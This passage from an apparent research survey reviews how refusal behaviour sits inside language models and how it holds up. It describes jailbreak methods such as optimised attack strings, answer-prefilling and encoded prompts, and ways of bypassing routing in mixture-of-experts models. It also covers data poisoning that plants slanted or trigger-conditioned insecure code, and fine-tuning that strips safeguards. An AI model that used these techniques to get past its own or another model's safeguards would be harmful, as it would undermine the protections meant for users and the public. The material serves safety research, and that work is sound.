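In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the parts of a model responsible for refusal exist before safety training. They studied the pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful prompts. In each model, they searched for a small set of feed-forward neurons that could produce refusals with the other feed-forward neurons switched off.

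The researchers found a set of neurons in all three models that they call a refusal circuit. Each circuit contained under 1% of the candidate neurons, and with only the circuit running, each model refused every harmful prompt. Disabling the circuit almost eliminated the base model's refusals, while disabling the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that training can build on something already in the network. It doesn't show that the circuit recognises harm, because a circuit that made the model refuse everything would also make it refuse every harmful prompt.

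The circuits aren't unique. When the researchers ran the search several times on one model, the circuits overlapped by only 0.26 on average, measured as the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. At that level, two circuits of 100 neurons each would share about 41. If one model contains several working circuits, finding different neurons in two models doesn't mean that the models refuse in different ways.

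During SFT on Llama, the circuit changed gradually. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints' circuits fell from 0.98 to 0.78, even though Yu and colleagues started each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit, which makes overlap more likely. They didn't trace this drift under DPO or in the other two models.

They then tested whether the location of the circuit matters for training. They trained the instruction-tuned version of Mistral with SFT and DPO, updating either small trainable additions throughout the network, only the circuit, or only an equal number of random neurons. Each cell gives the violation rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, followed by the false refusal rate on XSTest.

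| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 1% | 34% / 5% | 40% / 1% |
| SFT, whole network | 17% / 19% | 1% / 28% | 1% / 8% |
| SFT, random neurons | 19% / 3% | 21% / 6% | 9% / 5% |
| SFT, circuit | 6% / 2% | 7% / 7% | 3% / 6% |
| DPO, whole network | 17% / 3% | 0% / 35% | 16% / 5% |
| DPO, random neurons | 7% / 4% | 0% / 8% | 38% / 2% |
| DPO, circuit | 1% / 3% | 0% / 18% | 8% / 6% |

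With SFT, training the circuit produced fewer violations than training random neurons in all three models. With DPO, the difference was large in Mistral, smaller in Llama, and absent on HarmBench in Qwen, where training the circuit also caused more false refusals than training random neurons. Despite its perfect HarmBench score, Qwen still gave unsafe answers to XSTest's harmful prompts 36% of the time after DPO on the circuit, compared with 1% after DPO on the whole network.

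The circuit's location therefore seems to matter more for training in some models than in others. The table can't show whether SFT and DPO act on different parts of a network, because the SFT runs used refusals from one dataset and the DPO runs used PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. It also can't confirm Zong and colleagues' conclusion that refusal sits mainly in feed-forward layers, because the search covered only those layers.

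### Experts and routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer. A router gives each expert a weight for the current token, and the token goes only to the $k$ experts with the highest weights. The output of the layer's expert part is:

$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's list of numbers, $p_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$, and $\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$ is that expert's output.

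Suppose a layer has three experts and uses the best two. For simplicity, suppose also that each expert outputs a single number, with positive values pushing the model towards complying and negative values towards refusing. The table shows one harmful prompt.

| State of the model | Router weights for A, B, C | Outputs of A, B, C | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +2, −1, −3 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.7 |
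| Training changes expert A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1, −1, −3 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| Training changes the router | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | +2, −1, −3 | 0.3 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.8 |

Both changes produce a refusal, and preference training can lead to either because its loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not on which part of the network produced them. But if only the router has changed, expert A is as harmful as before, and a new wording that leads the router back to A could restore the harmful answer.

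Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found signs of this in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Before safety training, between 10% and 47% of the model's answers were harmless across three kinds of prompts written to defeat refusal. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised the share to 99–100%. When the researchers made the fine-tuned model use the original model's routing, the share fell to between 54% and 61%. About a quarter to a half of the improvement remained, so the experts had changed, but not enough to make the model reliably safe with the original routing.

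Their alternative looks for experts that are more active on disguised prompts that defeat refusal than on plainly worded versions that the model refuses. It trains only those experts, with the routing fixed, and then trains the router to send the disguised prompts along the same routes as the plain ones. After training, 100% of answers were harmless under normal routing and 94 to 96% under the original routing.

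This comparison somewhat favours the targeted method. Full fine-tuning had changed the routing five to nine times as much, so restoring the old routing disturbed that model much more. Its experts may also have adapted to the new routes. Other tests provide better support. Returning the selected experts to their original weights cut the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, whereas doing the same to randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. An attack designed to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 60% of the time after full fine-tuning and 12% of the time after the targeted method.

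Liang and colleagues report the same routing shortcut in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral 8x7B, which has 8. In Qwen, targeted training raised the false refusal rate from 5% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the training prompts, while full fine-tuning raised it to at least 50%. All the training taught the models to imitate written refusals, so the study shows that safety training can lead to the routing shortcut, but not how often DPO does.

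The locations don't match those found in dense models either. In OLMoE, 86 to 96% of the experts Liang and colleagues selected were in the first 4 of 16 layers, whereas Zong and colleagues pointed to layers 8 to 11 of 28 or 32 in dense models. But the two methods measure different things. Liang and colleagues chose experts by how their use changed between prompts, and it changed most in the early layers.

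### DPO on shared experts

Some mixture-of-experts models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train only these experts, so that the new safety behaviour wouldn't depend on routing. They trained four chat models on 41,251 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and changed at most 0.25% of the parameters. The table gives violation rates before and after training, with capability as the average score on five benchmarks.

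| Model | Parameters | Plain harmful prompts | Prompts written to defeat refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14B | 28% to 16% | 66% to 58% | 49.9 to 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16B | 61% to 9% | 70% to 47% | 43.9 to 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30B | 21% to 2% | 54% to 34% | 61.5 to 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 6% to 1% | 32% to 24% | 69.6 to 69.2 |

DPO on one public dataset improved four mixture-of-experts models with very little loss of capability, though the size of the improvement varied widely. On plain harmful prompts, training divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 17 in DeepSeekMoE, 11 in GLM, 6 in Qwen3.5 and 2 in Qwen1.5. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show that shared experts are the best place to train. The study's metrics also leave out false refusals, which might account for some of the gain.

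Meng and colleagues had also counted neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. In three of the models, these neurons were about 0.9 times as common in shared experts as in the other experts. In Qwen1.5, where training helped least, the ratio was only 0.63. Perhaps training works better where more of these neurons are already present. Four models are too few to establish that, especially as they also differ in family, size and earlier safety training.

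### Refusal spread across components

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested whether a single direction also controls refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. It largely does, since suppressing a direction in the output of a whole layer made the models answer 66 to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and its system prompt.

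The researchers then tried to get the same effect from individual experts. They first searched all layers, but considered only experts that the router used at clearly different rates for harmful and harmless prompts. The expert they selected gave 78% of the whole-layer effect on average. When they instead considered every expert in the layer where the whole-layer method worked best, the average was 54%. The strongest layer for refusal therefore didn't necessarily contain the strongest expert, and some of the signal bypassed the experts.

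Safety instructions in the system prompt made the experts matter less. Within the layer chosen by the whole-layer method, intervening on the experts produced 76% of the full effect without a system prompt and 46% with a safety-related one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts may hold refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention applies instructions from the prompt. This might also help explain why Llama 2 kept refusing when it had its system prompt, but neither study tested attention separately.

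They also found that routing statistics were a poor guide to which experts are involved in refusal. Experts that the router used clearly more or clearly less often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones were better targets than randomly chosen other experts in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. This seems to conflict with the results of Liang and colleagues, who also used routing to select experts but compared two wordings of the same harmful request, one that the model refused and one that it answered. Comparing harmful with harmless requests may instead pick out experts that detect harm and have little to do with refusing.

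### State-space and diffusion models

Meng and colleagues call their models hybrid because the models combine shared experts with routed ones. "Hybrid" can also describe a network that mixes attention with state-space layers. A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each token, whereas attention can access every earlier token directly.

A state-space model still predicts one token at a time, so developers can compute the DPO loss the same way as for a transformer. But refusal could happen in a different place. If a harmful phrase appears early in a long prompt, a later state-space layer can respond to it only if the model's running summary of the prompt has retained it. None of the localisation or mixture-of-experts studies described here isolates the effect of replacing attention, so they provide no evidence on whether harmlessness training works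 equally well without it.

Diffusion language models change the loss itself. In the common masked form, the model starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. An ordinary language model gives an answer of $n$ tokens an exact log-probability, which is the sum that DPO uses:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

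Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. A diffusion model can reach the same answer by many routes, and the answer's probability combines them all. If the model fills in one blank at a time in random order, the probability is an average over every possible order $s$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{s} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi\big(y_{s(i)} \mid x,\; y_{s(1)}, \ldots, y_{s(i-1)}\big)$$

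A 10-token answer can be generated in about 3.6 million orders, and a full refusal has far too many to compute this sum. Developers can instead use a sample of orders to estimate the average of the logarithms. The average over all orders is never higher than the true log-probability. For a two-token answer with a probability of 0.4 in one order and 0.1 in the other, the true log-probability is $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$, but the average of the logarithms is about −1.61.

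DPO needs four such values for each pair, one for each answer under both the policy and the reference model. Each estimate can be too low by a different amount, so the errors don't generally cancel, and the margin can be too large or too small. Sampling only a few orders also adds random noise, which doesn't average out in the loss because $-\log \sigma$ rises more when the margin is too low than it falls when the margin is too high by the same amount. Developers can still train a diffusion model on preference pairs this way, but they are optimising an approximation to the DPO loss.

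Shallow training might also look different in a diffusion model, which can fill in the middle of an answer before the beginning. The opening words therefore needn't determine the rest as they do in an ordinary model. None of the localisation studies includes a diffusion model, so their findings about layers and opening tokens may not apply.

### Do similar internals show that a method transfers?

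Different training methods can lead to the same refusal structure. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction both in models trained with preference optimisation and in models trained with fine-tuning only. Finding one in a new architecture therefore doesn't show whether DPO would have produced it there. Some of the similarity between models may not come from safety training, since Yu and colleagues found refusal circuits in models that had only been pretrained.

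Internal measurements would be stronger evidence if they predicted the result of training in advance. Yu and colleagues come closest to this. They located each circuit before training, then tested whether training it worked better than training random neurons. It did in all three models with SFT, but not in Qwen with DPO. Researchers could test the pattern in the shared experts similarly by counting the harm-sensitive neurons in several new models, predicting which models would gain most from DPO, and then training them all with the same pairs.

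For now, internal evidence is more useful for showing that two similar results are not equivalent. In OLMoE, full fine-tuning and targeted training both made nearly every answer harmless, so a developer who looked only at violation rates would have judged them equally successful. Only tests that changed or attacked the routing showed that one of the models depended heavily on which experts its router chose.

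## Is refusal training more durable in larger models?

A model that refuses well after training can still fail later in two ways. A user may find a prompt that gets past the refusals, or someone may weaken them by fine-tuning the model again. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model can resist one kind of failure and still be vulnerable to the other. Larger models are not consistently better at resisting hostile prompts, and most of the evidence suggests that they lose their refusals faster when fine-tuned again.

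### Hostile prompts and released models

The human red-teaming of 2022 suggested that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow, but *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between size and robustness in six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tested 18 automated attack methods on 33 models and defences. Attack success was stable within families and varied widely between them, so they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

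HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the output is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even a poor one such as faulty malicious code. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate whether a model complies from how well it can do the task. The exception was requests for copyrighted text, where the output had to contain the text. On these requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because small models couldn't reproduce the text.

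One of their experiments shows how much training can matter at a fixed size. GCG's computer-optimised strings had almost the same attack success rate against the 7B (32%) and 13B (30%) chat versions of Llama 2. The researchers then trained a 7B Mistral model on GCG attacks that they kept updating as the model changed, and GCG's success rate against it was 6%. The training helped less against attacks unlike the ones it included.

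A much newer comparison, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), also found no general benefit from size. The researchers tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of harmful prompts, two of which include 56 known techniques for defeating refusal, and added their own attacks. Gemma models became safer with size, but GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and the distilled DeepSeek models became less safe. The researchers concluded that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open families.

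That conclusion describes the released models accurately, but it doesn't show that size made them vulnerable, because developers may train each size differently and the models differ in age. By the paper's figures, the attack success rate was 40.2% lower for a 14B Mistral model from December 2025 than for a 7B one from 2023. Anyone comparing only those two would attribute to size any improvement that came from what the developer had learned in between. Li and colleagues acknowledge that safety data, methods and effort aren't comparable across their models.

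Their results also show that training after pretraining can have a large effect on safety even when size stays the same. The two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, share a base model but differ markedly in safety. A similar gap between models of different sizes is therefore weak evidence that size caused it.

### When reasoning helps

Some of the models can answer either directly or after written reasoning, using the same weights, so comparing the two modes holds size and training constant. The table gives attack success on SorryBench, one of the two sets with known attack techniques, before the researchers added attacks of their own.

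| Model | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Reasoning or answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. By that rule, reasoning tripled the unsafe rate in Qwen3 32B, but it only roughly doubled the rate when counting final answers alone. On average across the four models, final answers were only about 1.5 points less safe with reasoning than without, so most of the apparent decline in safety was in the reasoning text. Whether harmful reasoning text matters depends on whether users can read it.

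Reasoning helped more consistently against attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer. These attacks exploit the shallowness that Qi and colleagues described, because the attacker writes the opening words, which safety training changes most. Under the strongest attack of this kind, 35% of GPT-OSS 120B's responses on AdvBench were unsafe when it didn't reason, and none were when it did. A model that reasons can reconsider after a bad start. The three safest models in the study all reason, which is partly why Li and colleagues consider reasoning ability and training more important than size. All three are also mixture-of-experts models, but the researchers don't claim that this architecture made them safer.

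### A fixed attacker can miss faults in a stronger model

Most safety tests use the same attacks on every model. Li and colleagues, for example, had a 14B Qwen model write one attack text to add to each request, then used the same text on every target, including models many times larger. Such a test measures how many weaknesses that attacker can find, which may be far fewer than the target has.

Suppose that a small model has 100 weaknesses and an attacker finds 40% of them, while a large model has 150 and the attacker finds 15%. The attacker would find 40 failures in the small model and about 23 in the large one, even though the large model has more weaknesses. This could easily happen if the large model's weaknesses involve subtler wording, or if its developer has trained it against well-known attacks. According to Canale, any measure that counts failures found by a fixed procedure fails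 to account for the strength of the red-teaming.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since some attacks only work on capable models. For example, a model must be able to decode an encoded request to comply with it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, encoded prompts raised the attack success rate of an 80B Qwen model more than fourfold. Canale also cites work in which larger models copied bad behaviour after fewer examples in the prompt.

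Even when an automated attack adapts to each model, the comparison between model sizes depends on whether the attack is limited by steps or by computation. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attacks on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps. Each step takes more computation on a larger model, because the attack has to run the model. The sizes therefore look about equally robust when the number of steps is fixed, but larger models look more robust when the amount of computation is fixed. Either limit is valid, but a paper that reports results for only one can mislead readers.

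*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that, among instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, larger models cost more to attack, but their resistance didn't improve to the same degree. The benefit of size also depended on the type of attack. A higher cost still helps protect against an attacker with little money, but it helps less against one who can develop an attack on a small open model and reuse it on a large one.

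### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes on this question, mostly with classifiers. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion or more, to sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. One task used Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. An attack succeeded if adding a string to the text made the classifier change a correct answer. Classifiers don't refuse anything, but small ones do these tasks nearly as well as large ones, so differences in basic competence distort the comparison between sizes less.

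Before any training against attacks, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia to under 20% for the largest. On spam, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to fool.

The researchers then used adversarial training, in which developers attack the current model, add the successful and unsuccessful attempts to a pool, train on a sample from it, and repeat. Five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds, but they still needed more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process. A model with ten times the parameters would have to learn from about a tenth as many examples to use the same total computation. In Canale's reanalysis of the Pythia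 runs, however, the defender's computation grew more slowly than model size.

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains more. On spam, the relation was close to a power law, which can be written as:

$$A = c_N\,D^{\,s}$$

$A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ is the defender's, and $c_N$ is a number that depends on model size. The exponent $s$ was below 1 at every size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling $D$ would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much computation.

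Attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence in larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues, but this extrapolates from one kind of training on simple tasks. Larger models also resisted the attack better when the researchers moved the added string to a slightly different place in the text, but no model resisted it reliably when the string came at the beginning.

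The study's one test of refusal used the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, and robustness rose steadily with size. The researchers attacked only prompts that a model had initially refused, which were 56% of all prompts for the 0.5B model and 98% for the 14B model. The 0.5B model was therefore probably tested on the easiest cases, which should have made it look more robust, but it still did worse than the larger models.

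This seems to contradict *HarmBench* and Li and colleagues, but the studies cover different sizes. Howe and colleagues included models well below 3B, while *HarmBench* started at 7B and Li and colleagues at 3B. Resistance might improve up to a few billion parameters and then level off, much as overall safety scores did in the comparison by Deniz and colleagues, but results from released Qwen models can't confirm this. Howe and colleagues think the trend comes from larger models learning more from their safety training, and their classifier results make this plausible.

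### Why later fine-tuning might undo refusals

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model for another purpose, which can weaken its refusals. Li and colleagues tested a 70B Llama 3.1 model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. Under one of the milder attacks, the success rate on AdvBench rose from 8% before this distillation to 59% after it, so the model's size didn't protect its refusals. Distillation did less damage elsewhere, and some models even resisted the milder attacks better afterwards, but Li and colleagues found that it generally weakened safety.

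*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, called elasticity, for why refusals might be so easy to lose. The argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits, so the better a model fits a dataset, the more it can compress the data.

The second step treats pretraining, safety training and later fine-tuning as three datasets that one model of limited capacity has to compress together. Fitting the pretraining text poorly adds far more to the total error, because that dataset is much larger. The best compromise is therefore to preserve the fit to the pretraining text at the expense of the small safety dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that directs resources to a large city ahead of the villages.

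The third step measures the sacrifice. Let $\gamma$ be a measure of how badly the model fits a dataset, and let $l$ be the amount of later fine-tuning data relative to the safety data. The paper's theorem states that, for small $l$:

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{safety}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pretraining}}}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{safety}}|}$$

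$|D|$ is the size of a dataset, and $\Theta$ means the two sides grow in proportion, apart from a bounded factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a little new fine-tuning spoils the fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The researchers liken the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

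One of the theorem's simplifying assumptions is that the model fits all three datasets jointly. In practice, developers train on them in sequence, and the order and learning rate affect what a model retains. The theorem also doesn't directly cover model size. The ratio $k$ depends on the amount of data, so a larger model trained on the same data would have the same $k$. Support for the claim that elasticity grows with size therefore has to come from experiments.

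### The elasticity experiments

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards its earlier behaviour than forward to its later behaviour. They saved three copies of a model during SFT, collected answers from each, and trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and vice versa. In Llama 2 7B and 13B and Llama 3 8B, the loss was always lower going back, but on safety data the difference was often tiny. For Llama 2 7B, the loss between the first and last copies was 0.2845 going back and 0.2883 going forward.

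In the second experiment, which comes closer to the practical worry, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. According to the paper, a model far from its pretrained behaviour returns to it quickly and then resists further change.

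To test size, they repeated the second experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later. A separate test compared checkpoints of the small TinyLlama model after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later checkpoints showed the same pattern. The theorem does predict an effect of pretraining data, since more data raises $k$. If the larger Qwen models also trained on more text, part of the apparent effect of size could be due to the extra data.

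The paper reports that elasticity increases with model size, but its limitations section leaves a quantitative analysis of that relationship to future work. The experiments covered three sizes from one model family, which is too few for such an analysis. They also used supervised fine-tuning for safety training, so the results don't show whether refusals learned from preference pairs would fade at the same speed.

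A simpler explanation for the size result is that larger models may learn faster from any fine-tuning data, as several earlier experiments in refusal training suggested. They would then pick up unsafe behaviour faster even if elasticity didn't pull them back towards pretraining. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning models towards behaviour equally far from the safety data and the pretraining text. If larger models still changed faster, elasticity wouldn't be needed to explain the size result.

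### Harmful examples hidden in fine-tuning data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested more models in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a training set, whether on purpose or through careless selection. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models that had already received safety training, drawn from eight series and ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful.

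One set contained helpful answers to harmful requests. A second contained politically slanted answers, and a third taught models to write insecure code under a particular condition. The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training, and fitted the increase to model size, allowing each series its own baseline:

$$\text{increase in score} = \alpha_{\text{series}} + \beta \log N$$

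$N$ is the number of parameters, and the fit also adjusts for the share of harmful examples. For the harmful requests, $\beta$ was 0.063 after five passes over the data, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more. For political slant, $\beta$ was 0.040, which was also statistically significant. For insecure code, $\beta$ was positive but not statistically significant.

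The fit gives each series its own baseline, so it compares small and large models within a series. This removes differences between developers that affect all sizes equally, but not differences in how one developer trained each size or the effect of using the same learning rate for every model.

Gemma 2 was an exception, since its larger models were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation might explain this, or that the 2B model was unusually vulnerable, since it was more susceptible than other models of its size. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had also found larger models easier to poison, in a sentiment classification experiment with models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. But as Bowen and colleagues point out, in the paper's other experiment the 11B model was less susceptible than the two smaller models.

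Bowen and colleagues consider two explanations for their main result. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to remove. The results for political slant favour the first explanation, because a model can learn a bias without losing its refusals. To help settle the question, they propose checking whether size matters more for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

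### A greater chance of failure and a greater harm

Their score for harmful requests also combines two things that need separating. It rises when a model stops refusing, and it rises when the answer is more specific and convincing. A large model could therefore gain more than a small one even if both stopped refusing equally often, simply because it writes better answers. The expected harm from a harmful request is the product of the two:

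$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{model complies}) \times \text{harm if it complies}$$

If a large model complied half as often as a small one but its answers were three times as harmful, the expected harm would be 50% higher. HarmBench counts attempts, so it mostly measures how often a model complies. How harmful the answers are depends on the model's knowledge, and can grow with size even if safety training works equally well in every model.

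In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also from FAR.AI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimated both factors for Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and computer security, and how accurately it answered harmless multiple-choice questions in related subjects. They multiplied compliance by accuracy to get what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the increase in that product after a model's safeguards are removed, either by further fine-tuning or by suppressing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described.

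In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% in the 1B Llama to about 85% in the 405B. Losing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% with the safeguards in place and reached as much as 95% without them. Suppose, for simplicity, that compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both models:

| Model | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.03 | 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 | 0.49 |
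| Llama 405B | 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.04 | 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 | 0.77 |

The larger model's gap is more than 1.5 times the smaller model's, even though both lose the same amount of refusal. In practice, compliance may also rise more in larger models, as FAR.AI reported in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, an earlier summary of its chemistry results. That would widen the gap further.

The product probably understates the difference in knowledge between models. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so an accuracy of 55% corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers, and 85% to knowing about 80%. But Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their measure could overestimate the danger, because answering harmless questions is easier than giving somebody usable help with a weapon. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' ordinary answers by 10 to 30 points. The loss was smaller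 in larger models, which is another reason a large model without safeguards could be more useful to a criminal.

The researchers also conclude that refusal improves with scale, because the product of accuracy and compliance stayed roughly constant across model sizes while the safeguards were intact. If accuracy rises from 55% to 85% and the product doesn't change, compliance must have fallen by about a third. But the differences are between very small numbers, the models come from three separate Llama releases, and Llama 3.3 70B complied far more often than the rest.

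A low violation rate at release is therefore a poor guide to the harm a model with public weights could eventually do, especially as models become more capable. A company that keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning is at less risk of this kind of loss, and tests with hostile prompts matter more for it.

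## What evidence would show that a method generalises?

Researchers often report that a safety method generalises when it works on a few models. "Generalises" can mean at least five things, and an experiment that supports one may be no evidence for the others. In the table, a gain is an improvement over a baseline, such as plain DPO, with no increase in false refusals.

| Claim | Experiment that would support it | Result that would refute it |
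|---|---|---|
| The result repeats | Train the same model several times with new random seeds | Further runs show no gain on average |
| It holds in other families | Train models of similar size from several independent families | Many of the families show no gain |
| It holds across sizes | Train at least five sizes of one family | The gain disappears or reverses at some sizes |
| It predicts a larger model | Fit a trend to the smaller sizes, publish a prediction, then train the largest | The largest model falls outside the predicted range |
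| It holds in another architecture | Train a dense and a mixture-of-experts model with the same pretraining data | Only one of them gains, or the gain depends on the routing |

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Repeating a run with a new seed is the easiest of these experiments, but three runs leave considerable uncertainty. If violation rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the average is about 5 points with three runs and 2.5 with five. Researchers also have to check that a new seed changes the run. In Li's experiments it often didn't until Li fixed a bug.

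Several of the 2026 papers on safety DPO tested only three or four models. A large gain in each of four families is good evidence about those families but weaker evidence about a fifth. If gains and losses were equally likely, a method would improve all four families by chance one time in 16 ($(1/2)^4 = 1/16$). With six families, that chance falls to one in 64. A method that helps only 60% of families would still improve all four 13% of the time. These figures assume that the families are independent, but two of the four models that Liu and colleagues trained are Llamas.

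Researchers need to specify whether they expect the method to help at every model size or to help by the same amount at each size. Predicting a larger model's results before they are known is a stricter test, because nobody can adjust the trend to fit them. This test also matters most to a developer planning an expensive run. Bai and colleagues' warning about judging the alignment tax from small models shows how such a prediction can fail.

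Architecture is the hardest property to isolate. Released dense and mixture-of-experts models usually also differ in developer, pretraining text and earlier safety training. A clean comparison needs two models with the same pretraining text and similar pretraining compute. Researchers would also have to attack the routing, since the OLMoE experiments produced low violation rates that depended on it.

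### Measuring the effort that safety takes

A method can work at every size and still take far more effort on larger models. In October 2026, Canale proposed measuring that effort, which he calls the alignment burden. It is the amount of a stated resource, such as data or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model from a given starting point to a fixed safety target. His hypothesis is that the burden for each kind of risk follows a power law:

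$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

$N$ stands for the model's capability, which Canale mainly measures by the number of parameters. The constant $a$ sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the effort grows with size. Both depend on the training method and the test as well as the risk, so a better method could change them.

Canale describes three ways to measure the burden:

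- **Failures found:** the number of distinct failures that a fixed attack procedure finds with a fixed budget.
- **Effort to target:** the safety data or compute needed to bring the violation rate below a limit.
- **Capability cost:** the capability lost by the time the model reaches the target, which is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety.

The number of failures found depends on how strong the attacker is, the effort depends on the training recipe, and the measured loss of capability depends on which tests are used. Canale therefore recommends using at least two of these measures and treating any disagreement between them as information.

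Canale's target also sets a maximum false refusal rate on harmless prompts and a maximum loss of capability, so that a model can't succeed by refusing everything. A model that reaches a 5% violation rate only by exceeding one of these limits hasn't met the target.

To see what an exponent means, take the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The larger has 144 times as many. If the burden in compute has an exponent of 0.48, then:

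$$144^{0.48} \approx 11$$

The larger model needs about 11 times as much compute to reach the target. But the larger model uses about 144 times as much compute per training example, so it needs only about a thirteenth as many examples. If the exponent were 1, it would need 144 times the compute and the same number of examples.

Canale uses an exponent of 1 as the dividing line because he compares the burden of safety training with a budget that grows in proportion to model size. Below 1, safety training takes a shrinking share of that budget, though the total effort still rises if the exponent is positive. Above 1, it takes a growing share, which Canale calls alignment debt.

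He also preregistered his studies, meaning that he published the analysis and the rule for interpreting it before seeing the results. The rule uses a margin of 0.1 around 1 and a 95% confidence interval for each exponent, widened to allow for the number of analyses:

| Position of the whole interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Scaling helps |
| Between 0.9 and 1.1 | Safety keeps pace |
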